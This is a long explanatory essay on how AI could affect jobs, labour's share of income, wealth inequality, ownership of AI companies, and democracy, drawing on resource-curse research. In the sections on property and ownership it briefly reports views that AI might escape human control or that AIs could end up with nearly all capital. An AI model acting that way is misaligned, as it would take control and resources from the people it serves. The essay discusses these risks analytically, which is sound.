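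Elmendorf told the Harvard Gazette that AI's effects on the labour market so far have "very little predictive power" for the next five to 15 years. There are good reasons to agree with him. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise for decades and then collapse when few human tasks are left. The ADP data also end in June 2026, before the best AI agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index more than doubled.

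Berger is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment. He expects many separate disruptions over years or decades, some of them fast and very unpleasant for the people involved. But he advises readers not to trust confident predictions about the labour market, including his own.

National unemployment figures could look normal for some time even if AI is having an effect. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models AI taking over cognitive work in the period to 2030, while displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. In the mildest of its three scenarios, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and only a tenth of a point to the unemployment rate, which often moves by that much from one month to the next.

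### What the figures would look like if labour were becoming obsolete

A fall in employment would not by itself show that labour was becoming obsolete. Dynan and colleagues mention a pleasant possibility in which AI raises most people's earnings and many choose to work less, so employment falls while hourly wages rise. In a recession, employment falls along with output. If labour were becoming obsolete, employment and real wages would eventually both fall while output kept growing, and lower interest rates would not bring the jobs back.

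The gap in the ADP data would also spread to older workers. There is already a slight sign of this among 26- to 30-year-olds. At firms in the sample since 2021, their employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations has fallen by 7% relative to the least exposed. But the difference almost disappears after allowing for education, and there is no similar gap among workers over 35. A large gap among 45-year-olds would be much more worrying, because it would mean experience no longer protected people.

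So far, young people's employment has grown in occupations less exposed to AI. If displaced office workers crowded into those occupations, pay there would fall too. Once robots could do those jobs, employment would fall in both exposed and less exposed occupations. The gap between them might then shrink, and studies that compare occupations could show an improvement while the situation got worse.

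New kinds of work would also stop helping workers. When AI made a product cheaper and customers bought more of it, firms would meet the extra demand with more compute instead of more staff. In the software example, a 60% increase in projects would no longer lead the company to hire two more programmers. Labour's share of income would keep falling during both expansions and recessions.

Workers' bargaining power might weaken before any of this was obvious in employment. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three American presidents, who points out that workers can demand better pay when they have several job offers. If offers became rarer, fewer people would dare to leave their jobs, and those who did would gain less by moving. Slow hiring may already be having this effect on young people. A much stronger sign of weaker bargaining power would be a large company maintaining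 its output through a long strike.

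## Who owns the capital and how unequal incomes could become

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts labour's share of output in American nonfarm businesses at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital. Because Americans own very unequal amounts of capital, incomes would become far more unequal than in any country on record if AI pushed labour's share towards zero and nothing else changed.

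### Why the figures differ

Other measures give different levels for the United States:

| Source | What it covers | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Businesses outside farming, second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Commerce Department | Employees' share of all income, third quarter of 2026 | 49.6% |
| International Labour Organization | Whole economy, latest estimate | 55.8% |

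By the Commerce Department figure reported in Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*, 2026 is likely to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income.

Part of the difference comes from the self-employed. Suppose a plumber with her own business makes $100,000 from 2,000 hours of work, and employees in the same sector earn $40 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes she earns $40 an hour too, so it counts $80,000 as pay and $20,000 as income from capital. The Commerce Department includes only employees in its figure, so it counts none of her income as pay, and it treats the earnings of many partners in law firms and hedge funds as profit. The bureau's series covers about 76% of GDP, leaving out government, non-profit organisations and the value of living in one's own home.

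Comparisons between countries can mislead for similar reasons. *Ücretin GSYH’deki payı Türkiye’de %34,5, dünyada %53* (Kıvanç, 2026) cites estimates that wages make up 62.9% of GDP in Germany and 29.6% in Ireland. The Irish figure is probably so low because multinational companies record large profits there, and it is a poor measure of how Irish workers live.

The bureau also revises its figures. In early 2026 it put labour's share at 53.8% for the last quarter of 2025 and called this a record low. A few months later, Hiring Lab (2026) reported 54.1% for the next quarter, also as a record low, which could be true only if the earlier figure had been revised up. The 52.8% seems to have been revised up too, because according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the bureau's first estimate for the third quarter was 53.0%, again the lowest on record. The long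 decline is real, but a change of a few tenths of a point between quarters means very little.

### How much of the fall is due to AI?

Most of the fall in labour's share happened before modern AI existed. On the Commerce Department's measure, it peaked at about 58% in 1970, and the decline sped up in the 2000s. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the decline to weaker unions and factory jobs moving abroad, and mentions AI only as a possible recent cause. Economists also point to cheaper computing, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very productive companies that employ few people.

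The most recent year's drop in labour's share does not look like machines replacing workers either. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, American businesses produced 2.1% more per hour and raised their prices by 4.7%, so the value of an hour's output rose by about 7%. Hourly pay rose by only 3.5%, so labour's share fell by about 3% of its previous level. Productivity grew at roughly its average rate since 1947, and total hours worked rose slightly. But prices rose unusually fast relative to labour costs, which increased profits.

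AI may have contributed to those profits. Information-technology companies now earn about 30% of the profits of the large companies in the S&P 500 index, up from less than 20% before the pandemic. They employ few people for their size. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about six times as much profit as Walmart in 2025 with fewer than a tenth as many employees.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, shows the same effect more clearly. UDN's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高* reports that employees' pay fell from 43.0% of GDP in 2024 to a record low of 41.3% in 2025. Officials attribute this to the AI boom, which has enlarged an electronics industry that needs a lot of equipment and relatively few workers. Demand for AI chips can therefore lower labour's share of GDP even if AI replaces no workers.

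AI could also lower the share by taking over the tasks of highly paid workers. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis told the Wall Street Journal that a computer science graduate might still find work, but at a lower salary than she had hoped. In Black Enterprise's *AI Could Hit Workers’ Paychecks Before It Takes Their Jobs* (2026), Acemoglu says he expects AI to affect wages more than employment, but that there is no convincing evidence yet of meaningful effects on wages. On present evidence, AI's replacement of workers probably explains little of the fall so far.

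### When a smaller share means higher pay

As in the bread economy, wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) proves that in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, the labour share at which wages are highest depends only on capital per worker.

In the simplest version of their model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 and technology otherwise constant, the wage is

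λ × k^(1 − λ)

where λ is labour's share and k is capital per worker. An economy with two machines per worker then behaves very differently from one with 50:

| Labour share | Wage with 2 machines per worker | Wage with 50 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 3.4 |

With two machines per worker, automation always lowers wages, because there are too few machines to take on more of the work. With 50 per worker, automation raises wages until labour's share has fallen to about 26%, then lowers them.

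Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's share of income is still above the level at which wages would be highest in all twelve rich countries they studied. They estimate that a 1% fall in the share raises wages in the United States by 2.4%, and that the falling share accounts for about 16% of real wage growth there between 1954 and 2019. In the other eleven countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, which they think slowed wage growth by about 6%.

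These estimates are much less secure than the proof, because they depend on the unit in which economists measure capital. In the simple version of the model, wages are highest when labour's share of income is 1/ln k, where k is the capital used per hour of work. If an hour of work uses $200 of capital, that share is 19%. But if the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, k is 0.2, and wages are highest when labour receives all the income. The natural unit would be the amount of capital that can do one worker's job, and nobody knows what that costs for the economy as a whole.

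The result also depends on competition. If labour's share falls because companies have gained the power to charge customers more or pay workers less, wages fall without an increase in output to make up for it. This could matter in the United States, where corporate profits before tax reached a record 13.2% of domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic.

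Autor and Kausik warn that even if they are right about wages, a falling labour share increases inequality, because most people own little capital.

### From unequal wages to unequal wealth

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everybody has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

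If everybody's capital earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would move towards the one for wealth as labour's share of income shrank. Imagine a country of 100 people. Ten of them receive 38% of all wages and own 85% of the capital, and the other 90 share the rest equally. The Gini coefficient is 0.28 for wages and 0.75 for wealth. Because the same ten people have the highest wages and the most capital, the Gini coefficient for income is the average of the two, weighted by labour's and capital's shares of income.

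| Labour share | Share of income going to the 90 | Income of one of the ten, compared with one of the 90 | Gini coefficient for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 48% | 10 times | 0.42 |
| 40% | 34% | 18 times | 0.56 |
| 10% | 20% | 37 times | 0.70 |
| 0% | 15% | 51 times | 0.75 |

The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. In this example, inequality passes that level when labour's share of income falls to about a quarter, long before work becomes worthless.

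Trammell and Patel expect the real outcome to be more unequal than this, because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. A cheap house in Kansas City doesn't help build or run robots, and its land is worth little. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

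Company shares would benefit much more from automation, and few people own many of them. The richest 1% of Americans hold 54% of the publicly traded shares that households own, the next 9% hold 39%, and the poorer half of the population hold 1%. The Gini coefficient for share ownership is therefore above 0.9. As of 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares at all.

Some of the fastest-growing companies are not on the stock market, so most people cannot buy shares in them directly. In the United States, private firms' share of corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology that outsiders find hard to value. A schoolteacher with $2,000 to invest cannot afford to investigate a start-up first, as a large fund can.

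### Why the gap could keep growing

If everyone saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, inequality would eventually stop rising. Trammell and Patel give a Gini coefficient of 0.95 as an example of where it might settle. But rich people tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because good financial advice and access to private companies are only worth paying for if you have a large sum to invest.

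Suppose one family earns 20% a year on its capital and saves four fifths of that, while another earns 15% and saves half. The first family's wealth grows by 16% a year and the second's by 7.5%. If they start with equal wealth, the first will be about 45 times as rich after 50 years. With returns of 5% and 4% and the same saving habits, it would be only 2.6 times as rich.

When machines need workers, the accumulation of capital partly corrects inequality by lowering returns and raising wages. People without capital can also save from their pay or start a business. If AI did all the work, including the work of entrepreneurs, there would be no wages to save, and almost all new fortunes would come from old ones. Young people would have to wait for an inheritance, and a family that spent its fortune could rarely rebuild it. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to set up trusts that stop their descendants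 from spending too much.

Trammell and Patel's argument about saving is more convincing than their argument about returns. If some people save more than others for decades, they will own most of the wealth even if everyone gets the same return. But small savers may not keep getting lower returns, since AI might make it much cheaper to assess private companies and pool small savings. Trammell and Patel accept this possibility, though they doubt that the gap in returns would close completely.

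The same problem applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they had many workers who could produce far more with modern equipment. If machines no longer needed workers, this advantage would disappear. A country with $10,000 of capital per person and one with $200,000 might both grow by 10% a year, but the first would always have a twentieth of the second's income.

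Companies might still build robot factories in poor countries, where land is cheap, but the profits would go to foreign owners. Natural resources would help some countries. American companies are already building data centres in the Gulf because it has plenty of oil. But natural resources earn only a small part of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

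### Who owns the leading AI companies?

Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public in late 2026 revealed much about who owns this leading AI company. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon would own about 14.7% of the company after the sale and Alphabet about 13.7%. Other investors include venture capital firms and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that the seven founders have about 240 million shares each, which would be worth about $19 billion at the top of the planned price range. Together they would own roughly 9% of the company.

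This both supports and weakens Trammell and Patel's worry about private companies. The sale would let ordinary investors buy shares directly, and many people already own a little of Anthropic through funds that hold Amazon and Alphabet. SpaceX, which also develops AI, sold shares to the public earlier in 2026. But investors in private companies had already made most of the gains. Menlo Ventures, for instance, had reportedly turned about $1 billion into a stake worth $14 billion. The public sale valued Anthropic at about $1.4 trillion, so the company would have to become worth almost $20 trillion for someone who bought shares in it to do as well.

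Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that each founder has pledged to give 80% of their shares to philanthropic causes. Giving away the shares would reduce the founders' fortunes but might not make capital less concentrated. American foundations generally have to spend at least 5% of their assets each year. If capital earned 20% a year, a foundation that spent only the minimum would still grow by about 15% a year.

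Owning shares in an AI company doesn't necessarily give someone control of it. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic's founders would jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Another special share lets a trust choose most of the board. The trust is supposed to balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects. Amazon's 1.92 billion Class N shares in the company carry no votes.

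A company developing dangerous technology has good reasons to limit the influence of investors who want quick profits. But limiting shareholders' influence means that widespread share ownership could replace people's lost wages without replacing the bargaining power they had from being able to refuse work, since a small shareholder can only sell her shares to somebody else.

### Would today's owners keep their property?

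Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, thinks it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but still obeys human owners under the property laws of 2025. He thinks it more realistic that nobody could control such AI. If people keep control, he expects their ideas about property to change a great deal as goods become abundant.

Property law has changed before. Governments that abolished slavery cancelled some of the most valuable property claims in their countries. But new laws usually benefit whoever has the power to make them, so they could give owners even more protection. Existing property law also doesn't have to last for centuries to produce extreme inequality, since 50 years was enough in the example of the two families.

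Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more basic objection in *Dos Capital*. He agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he thinks some of the unstated ones are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will survive, remain in control and own most of the capital, even though AI is better than they are at everything. He expects AIs to end up with nearly all the capital if the law allows them to own property, because they will be the best investors, and to find it hard to do business if it doesn't.

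In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, Kulveit similarly expects rapid change to create new kinds of capital that AIs will understand before people do, so that the human share of all capital falls to roughly zero.

Davidson points out that AIs need not own anything. An AI can manage a fortune without owning it, as human fund managers do now, but this would protect the owners only if the AI did what they wanted.

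Mowshowitz's objection is a good reason to doubt that today's shareholders will still own the capital in the distant future. But workers would be no better off if AIs took the capital than if billionaires kept it, and they might be much worse off.

### Does inequality matter if everyone has plenty?

Thompson asks why anyone would mind not owning robots if robots supplied everything they wanted. Mowshowitz says he would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, without ageing or death, even if other people owned galaxies. He also cites a recent review in *Nature* that found economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health. But Patel thinks it would be hard to justify some families owning galaxies even if everybody else had an income of $10 million a year.

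In the 100-person country, the 90 poorer people receive 48% of income at first and 15% after labour's share has fallen to zero. If total output grew tenfold in the meantime, their average income would roughly triple, and they could buy much more of most goods. But their share of spending would fall by more than two-thirds, so the ten rich people could more easily outbid them for land or anything else in fixed supply.

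The example is also optimistic, because it gives all 90 people some capital. In reality, a quarter of Americans would start with none, and abundant goods do not help people who have no money to buy them. Mowshowitz, like Alexander, thinks a very small tax would be enough to support them, if someone can still collect it.

Thompson argues that people judge their lives by comparison with others, which is why social media can make them miserable even as they grow richer. He accuses Trammell and Patel of assuming that people will stay envious and of ignoring how much they will still want things made by other people. His complaint about envy is fair, but inequality also has political effects. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham, who worries that rich people will use their money to tilt elections, buy pardons or take over the news media. The *Nature* review does not address this danger, and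 no country has had the levels of inequality that Trammell and Patel describe.

Trammell and Patel, like Goldstein and Salib, hope that people could keep some power through their ability to do great damage, for example with biological weapons. Kulveit replies that such weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines, and that a state that feared them might prefer fewer citizens.

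## What resource-rich states show about rulers who need few taxpayers

Oil-rich countries are the closest existing test of how rulers treat people they hardly need. A small workforce there can produce most of the government's income, so the government can pay its bills without taxing anybody else. Some of these governments provide their citizens with schools and hospitals, while others leave them destitute. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the bad cases, so their argument depends partly on how common those cases are and what causes them.

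### Two opposite predictions

Rent here means what a producer earns beyond the cost of production. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, the rent is $60. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, credits Hussein Mahdavy with giving "rentier state" its current meaning in 1970. Mahdavy meant a state that receives large rents from foreigners. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi added that the rents go directly to the state and that only a few people help to generate them. Copper can make a country a rentier state on this definition, but coffee usually can't, because farming employs many people and the farmers or traders receive most of the money.

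Eibl and Hertog (2023) note in *From Rents to Welfare* that scholars have drawn opposite conclusions about how rulers of resource-rich states will treat the public. Rentier state theorists, many of whom study the Middle East, expect rulers to keep the public quiet with generous welfare. Political scientists and economists who build formal models of these rulers expect them to neglect the public, because rulers gain little from productive workers and educated people are better at organising against them.

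Both predictions start from the same situation. A ruler with oil has little financial reason to educate people, but can easily afford to.

Even a generous ruler might use resource revenue to avoid sharing power. According to Ross, people who pay no taxes may be less likely to demand a say in government spending, and the government can also buy support with jobs and favours or pay for more police and soldiers. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, disputed the point about taxes, arguing that heavy taxation in the Middle East had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

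### Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Eibl and Hertog begin with two countries that were desperately poor in the 1970s. Each then spent decades under a single autocrat, Sultan Qaboos in Oman and Teodoro Obiang in Equatorial Guinea.

| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Resource income per person, 1995–2014 | just over $8,000 | just over $8,000 |
| Child or infant deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
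| Child or infant deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average, 2010 | 32 | 89 |

The figure for Oman is child mortality, while the figure for Equatorial Guinea is infant mortality, which normally leaves out deaths after the first birthday. The gap would be at least as wide if both figures used the same measure.

The comparison is a little unfair to Equatorial Guinea, which became a large oil producer only in the 1990s, about 30 years after Oman found oil. But in 2010, after years of being much richer than most of its neighbours, it still had a death rate above the average for sub-Saharan Africa. Obiang's small entourage controlled the oil money. The death rate did fall by 59% over the whole period, which suggests people can gain something from medical progress elsewhere even under a government that neglects them.

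Oman also fitted the pessimistic prediction in its first few years as an oil producer. Sultan Said, Qaboos's father, gave 75% of the 1968 budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He told British diplomats that Britain had lost India because it had educated the people there.

A revolt changed this. Rebels in the southern region of Dhofar, who had begun fighting in 1965, became openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to take over the whole country. Another group started organising young people in the rest of Oman in 1969. In July 1970, after this group had attacked the army, Qaboos deposed his father with British support. Within days he ordered new schools, clinics and water supplies. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 in December, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973.

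Confidential British reports from the time show that Qaboos and his British backers thought development would help prevent a revolution. Oil revenue let him fund both schools and soldiers. Total spending grew from less than 80 million rials in 1973 to more than 500 million in 1975, and he put 45% of the 1975 total into defence and security.

### When a threat of revolt leads to welfare

Eibl and Hertog conclude that rulers of oil-rich states prefer to keep the money and share it with the public only when they fear losing power. The threat has to come from an organised movement with mass support that wants to take over the central government. Buying off a rival prince privately costs less than sharing with the whole public. Separatists want their own state, so better schools across the country are unlikely to satisfy them.

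To test this beyond Oman, Eibl and Hertog compared each threatened country with a weighted mix of countries that faced no such threat. They weighted the mix to follow the same path as the threatened country before the threat appeared, so that any later difference is more likely to be a result of the threat. In the 15 years after a threat to the central government, secondary school enrolment in oil-rich countries was 15 percentage points higher than in the comparison mix. Access to health care and education also became more equal. Threatened governments without oil showed no consistent improvement, and neither did oil-rich ones that faced separatists.

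Most of the movements behind this result were left-wing, and Eibl and Hertog did not find the effect for religious or fascist movements. Perhaps only left-wing movements made demands that welfare could satisfy, but there were few religious or fascist movements to study.

Threats of revolt are not random, and neglect may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog also could not test whether oil rulers who face no threat do less for their people than rulers without oil, which is the comparison the intelligence curse depends on. Their work is better evidence about what makes an oil ruler generous than about whether oil makes rulers neglectful.

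Drago and Laine objected that a ruler who made concessions under threat could later withdraw them. Oman's government had defeated the Dhofar rebels by 1976, but it still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare lasts partly because cutting it gives people a cause to organise around. This would protect people less if AI surveillance could stop them organising. Repression also rose after threats in every group of countries that Eibl and Hertog studied, so rulers who shared their wealth used more force as well.

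### Does oil keep countries undemocratic?

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for each country's income, the Muslim share of its population, whether it belonged to the group of rich Western countries, and its own score five years earlier. Countries that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait scored about 1.5 points lower than he would otherwise have expected. The gap shrank but remained when he also allowed for being in the Middle East or sub-Saharan Africa.

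He found no such effect for exports of food and other crops. This difference is his most relevant evidence for the worry about AI, because farming needs many workers and oil production does not. But crops also earn smaller rents and bring governments less money, so the result does not show how much the need for workers mattered.

The main weakness is that oil-rich countries differ from others in ways that are hard to measure. If a country was already a monarchy with no tradition of elections when it found oil, comparing it with Denmark could make oil look like the cause of a lack of democracy that came before it. Researchers often address this with country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own average over time. Ross reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he included them.

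In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) collected data going back as far as 1800 to test whether countries became less democratic as they came to depend more on resources. Of 53 resource-reliant countries, only eight seemed to follow that pattern. In 19, democracy and resource income tended to rise together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Using statistical models with fixed effects that covered up to 163 countries, they also found no evidence that dependence on resources made countries less democratic.

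Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that a country's own history can't show how democratic it would have become without oil. Suppose oil states rise from 20 to 30 on a 100-point democracy scale while otherwise similar states without oil rise from 20 to 60. Someone who looked only at the oil states might conclude that oil was harmless. Both groups did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved further and faster.

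They also object that most of the long record comes from a time when governments received little oil money. No country produced $100 of oil per person in a year until 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until about 1970, a handful of international companies controlled most of the trade and kept most of the rents. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse terms. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974.

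Andersen and Ross found that oil and non-oil countries became democratic at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil countries. When Andersen and Ross reran Haber and Menaldo's models with the same data and fixed effects, but let the effect of oil change around 1980, they found that oil was associated with less democracy in the later period.

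The size of the effect is less certain. In one of these models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years if the change dates from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it dates from 1984. Andersen and Ross think both numbers are too low because the models mix dictatorships with democracies. They cite studies that found that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democratic but has no average effect on existing democracies.

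Researchers disagree about whether oil hinders democracy at all. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil rents on three measures of democracy and civil rights. There are also regional exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's research showing that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, nevertheless sees robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

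That claim seems likely to be right for the period since about 1980, because Andersen and Ross found the effect using the same methods that had seemed to refute it. But it supports the fear that AI will help dictators stay in power more than the fear that AI will end established democracies.

### Better-off people with less say

The evidence on health and education is more favourable to oil than it first appears. Most studies find that oil-rich countries do worse than others, but many compare countries with the same GDP per person, which can be misleading.

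Suppose a poor country sends 40% of its teenagers to school and would still do so today if it hadn't found oil. With oil, its GDP per person rises from $2,000 to $20,000, and it now sends 70%. Other countries with a GDP per person of $20,000 send 90%. The oil country is 20 points behind countries with the same income, but 30 points ahead of where it would have been without oil. The first comparison shows how much of its wealth the government shares, and the second shows whether people gained.

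In *The Resource Curse Exorcised*, Brock Smith (2013) studied countries that were not rich in resources until they made major discoveries after 1950. GDP per person and education rose and infant mortality fell, but democratic institutions weakened. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live better but have less influence.

### Norway and institutions built beforehand

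Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is one of the world's richest and most democratic countries. It invests its oil income in a national fund worth more than $1.7 trillion in 2025, or over $300,000 per person. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had honest officials, working courts and a critical press. Steinar Holden, an economist who has advised the Norwegian finance ministry, finds it hard to judge how far other countries could copy Norway.

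The usual explanation is that institutions built before the oil arrived protected the public. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), in *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, tested this idea in 12 developing countries. Like Eibl and Hertog, they compared each country with a weighted mix of others. On average, democracy scores ended up 8% lower than those of the comparison mix. The only two countries that had been highly democratic beforehand, India and Colombia, showed no significant change.

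Two countries are weak evidence for a general rule. Masi and Ricciuti dropped Malaysia, which had also scored high, because no mix of other countries matched its past closely enough. Their sample did not include Norway.

Some of the comparisons are also hard to believe. Vietnam stayed at −7 on a scale from −10 to 10, while its comparison reached about 6 after 30 years. But over a third of that comparison was Bulgaria and another eighth was Portugal, and both became democracies for reasons unrelated to a lack of oil. The Communist Party would probably have kept control of Vietnam even without oil.

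Masi and Ricciuti's main results also concern the years after discoveries had peaked, and they could check the effect of a first large discovery in only six countries. After the peak, rulers might expect to find less new oil and try harder to keep what remained for themselves. Rulers with AI income might never have that motive, since the income could keep growing.

Ross's results offer some further support for the idea that rich, well-governed countries are safer. In his model, a country of 20 million people that discovers a field exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points on his democracy scale if its income per person is $800 a year, but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Part of this difference comes from the form of his equations, but he also notes that large discoveries had no visible political effect in Britain, Norway or the United States.

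Masi and co-authors later argued, in a study of 62 developing countries, that the effect of resource income on a government's tax system depends on how tightly institutions limit the ruler and how easily the ruler can take the income. AI differs from oil on the second point, at least for now.

### Why AI might be less dangerous than oil

Private companies own the leading AI systems, so AI today looks more like oil before 1970 than after. The American government collects much less from corporate taxes than from income taxes, so it still needs people to earn wages. Andersen and Ross's evidence suggests that oil harmed democracy only once governments controlled the money. But until then, oil companies rather than ordinary citizens had the money and much of the power that came with it. Oil states took control within a few years in the 1970s, and a government could try to do the same with AI if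 it became the main source of national income.

The comparison with oil states fits only the few countries where AI companies, chip factories or very large data centres are located. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax or seize. If foreign AI replaced their workers, their governments would lose tax revenue from wages and gain little in return. These governments might neglect their people because they had no money, rather than because they had so much that they didn't need taxpayers.

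Competition could also shrink AI rents. Oil earns large rents because good fields are scarce and producers can limit supply. Suppose a computing task costs $10 to run. A company with the only capable model might charge $70 for it, but if several companies offered similar models, the price might fall to $11. Customers would then receive most of the benefit, and neither companies nor governments could rely as easily on AI rents for income.

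Competition would spread the income from compute among more owners, so a government could not depend on a single company and would find it harder to seize everything at once. But it would not restore the value of human work. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls to zero even in competitive markets, because the owners of compute earn a return on it.

The treatment of migrants in the Gulf is another reason to doubt the intelligence curse. In Kuwait and Qatar, foreigners do most of the work but have far fewer rights than citizens, who receive generous benefits whether or not the economy needs their labour. If rulers looked after people mainly because of their work, they would be expected to treat the foreigners better than the citizens. Citizenship and political ties seem to matter more there, though the benefits are easier to fund because the citizens are few and the oil income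 per citizen is enormous.

### Why AI might be more dangerous than oil

Oil-producing countries seem to become more democratic as their oil runs out. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examines 36 countries whose output had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them had become more democratic. After 15 years their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among oil producers, and by about 13 points in countries that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy became more common and elections grew more competitive.

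Other events around the time of the peak could explain some of this, but democracy scores followed the general trend until then and started to climb just as production fell. A similar fall in income would probably not bring democracy to a state that lived on AI, because companies can replace worn-out chips with better ones, and the income could keep growing. Rulers who expect oil to run out also have a reason to educate people for other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do, but a ruler who lived on AI would have no such reason.

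Oil states also trade with economies that run on human work. Equatorial Guinea's rulers can neglect their own people partly because people elsewhere produce the medicines, cars and weapons they buy. This makes oil states imperfect evidence for what would happen if nobody's work were necessary. The same point is mildly reassuring about large economies during the transition, because America and China could not import enough foreign labour to do without their own workers. Until AI can do nearly everything, their governments will depend on the public far more than the rulers of oil states do.

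After full automation, trade with the rest of the world would protect people less than it does now. Foreign workers would no longer produce the goods that rulers want, and foreign governments might not need their own people either. British diplomats in Oman pressed for schools and hospitals because they feared that the sultan's neglect of his people would lead to his overthrow. A foreign power would have less reason to care about such neglect if it did not think the people could revolt.

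Oil-rich rulers also still need people to protect them. Eibl and Hertog argue that repression is dangerous for a ruler partly because security forces may change sides. If AI replaced soldiers and officials, that risk would shrink, and the mechanism that produced Oman's schools would be much weaker. Qaboos spent heavily on both welfare and security, but with automated soldiers and police he might have needed to spend only on security.

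## Whether democracy grew out of the need for workers and soldiers

Fear of revolt led Oman's sultan to build schools, but he kept all the power. Many European elites of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries faced similar threats and also shared power. Some people who worry about AI think these elites gave ordinary people the vote because they needed them as workers and soldiers, or at least needed them not to revolt. If so, AI could remove the original reasons for democracy. But AI might not remove them all at once, and the historical evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

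### Why an elite might give away power

In the best-known version of the argument, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the vote makes the elite's promise to share credible. Goldstein and Salib use this version.

Suppose the elite's future income is worth 100 in total, and that under democracy the public would vote to take 30 of it. If a revolt succeeded, the elite would lose all 100, but the public would get only 60 because the fighting would destroy the rest. A revolt has a 50% chance of success and costs the public 10 whether or not it succeeds, so the public can expect to gain 20 by revolting.

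If the elite keeps its power and promises to share 30, the promise is worth only about 3 to the public. The public is organised enough to revolt in only about one year in ten, and in the other years the elite has no reason to pay. The public would therefore rather revolt than accept the promise. The vote is worth the full 30, because people can also use it in the years when they are not organised enough to revolt.

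If the public could threaten revolt nine years out of ten, the promise would be worth up to 27. The elite could then prevent a revolt by sharing whenever it felt threatened, without giving anyone the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may be why Germany, which had the largest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state long before it became a democracy.

This version of the model leaves out repression, which Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, add. Suppose repression would cost the elite 40 in total, with 25 going on soldiers and police and 15 lost because people who are on strike or in prison produce nothing. The elite then chooses whatever costs it least:

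| | Chance that a revolt succeeds | Cost of sharing power | Cost of repression | Expected loss from revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 30 | 40 | 50 | The public gets the vote |
| AI does the public's work | 50% | 30 | 25 | 50 | Repression |
| Surveillance makes policing cheaper | 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 | Repression |
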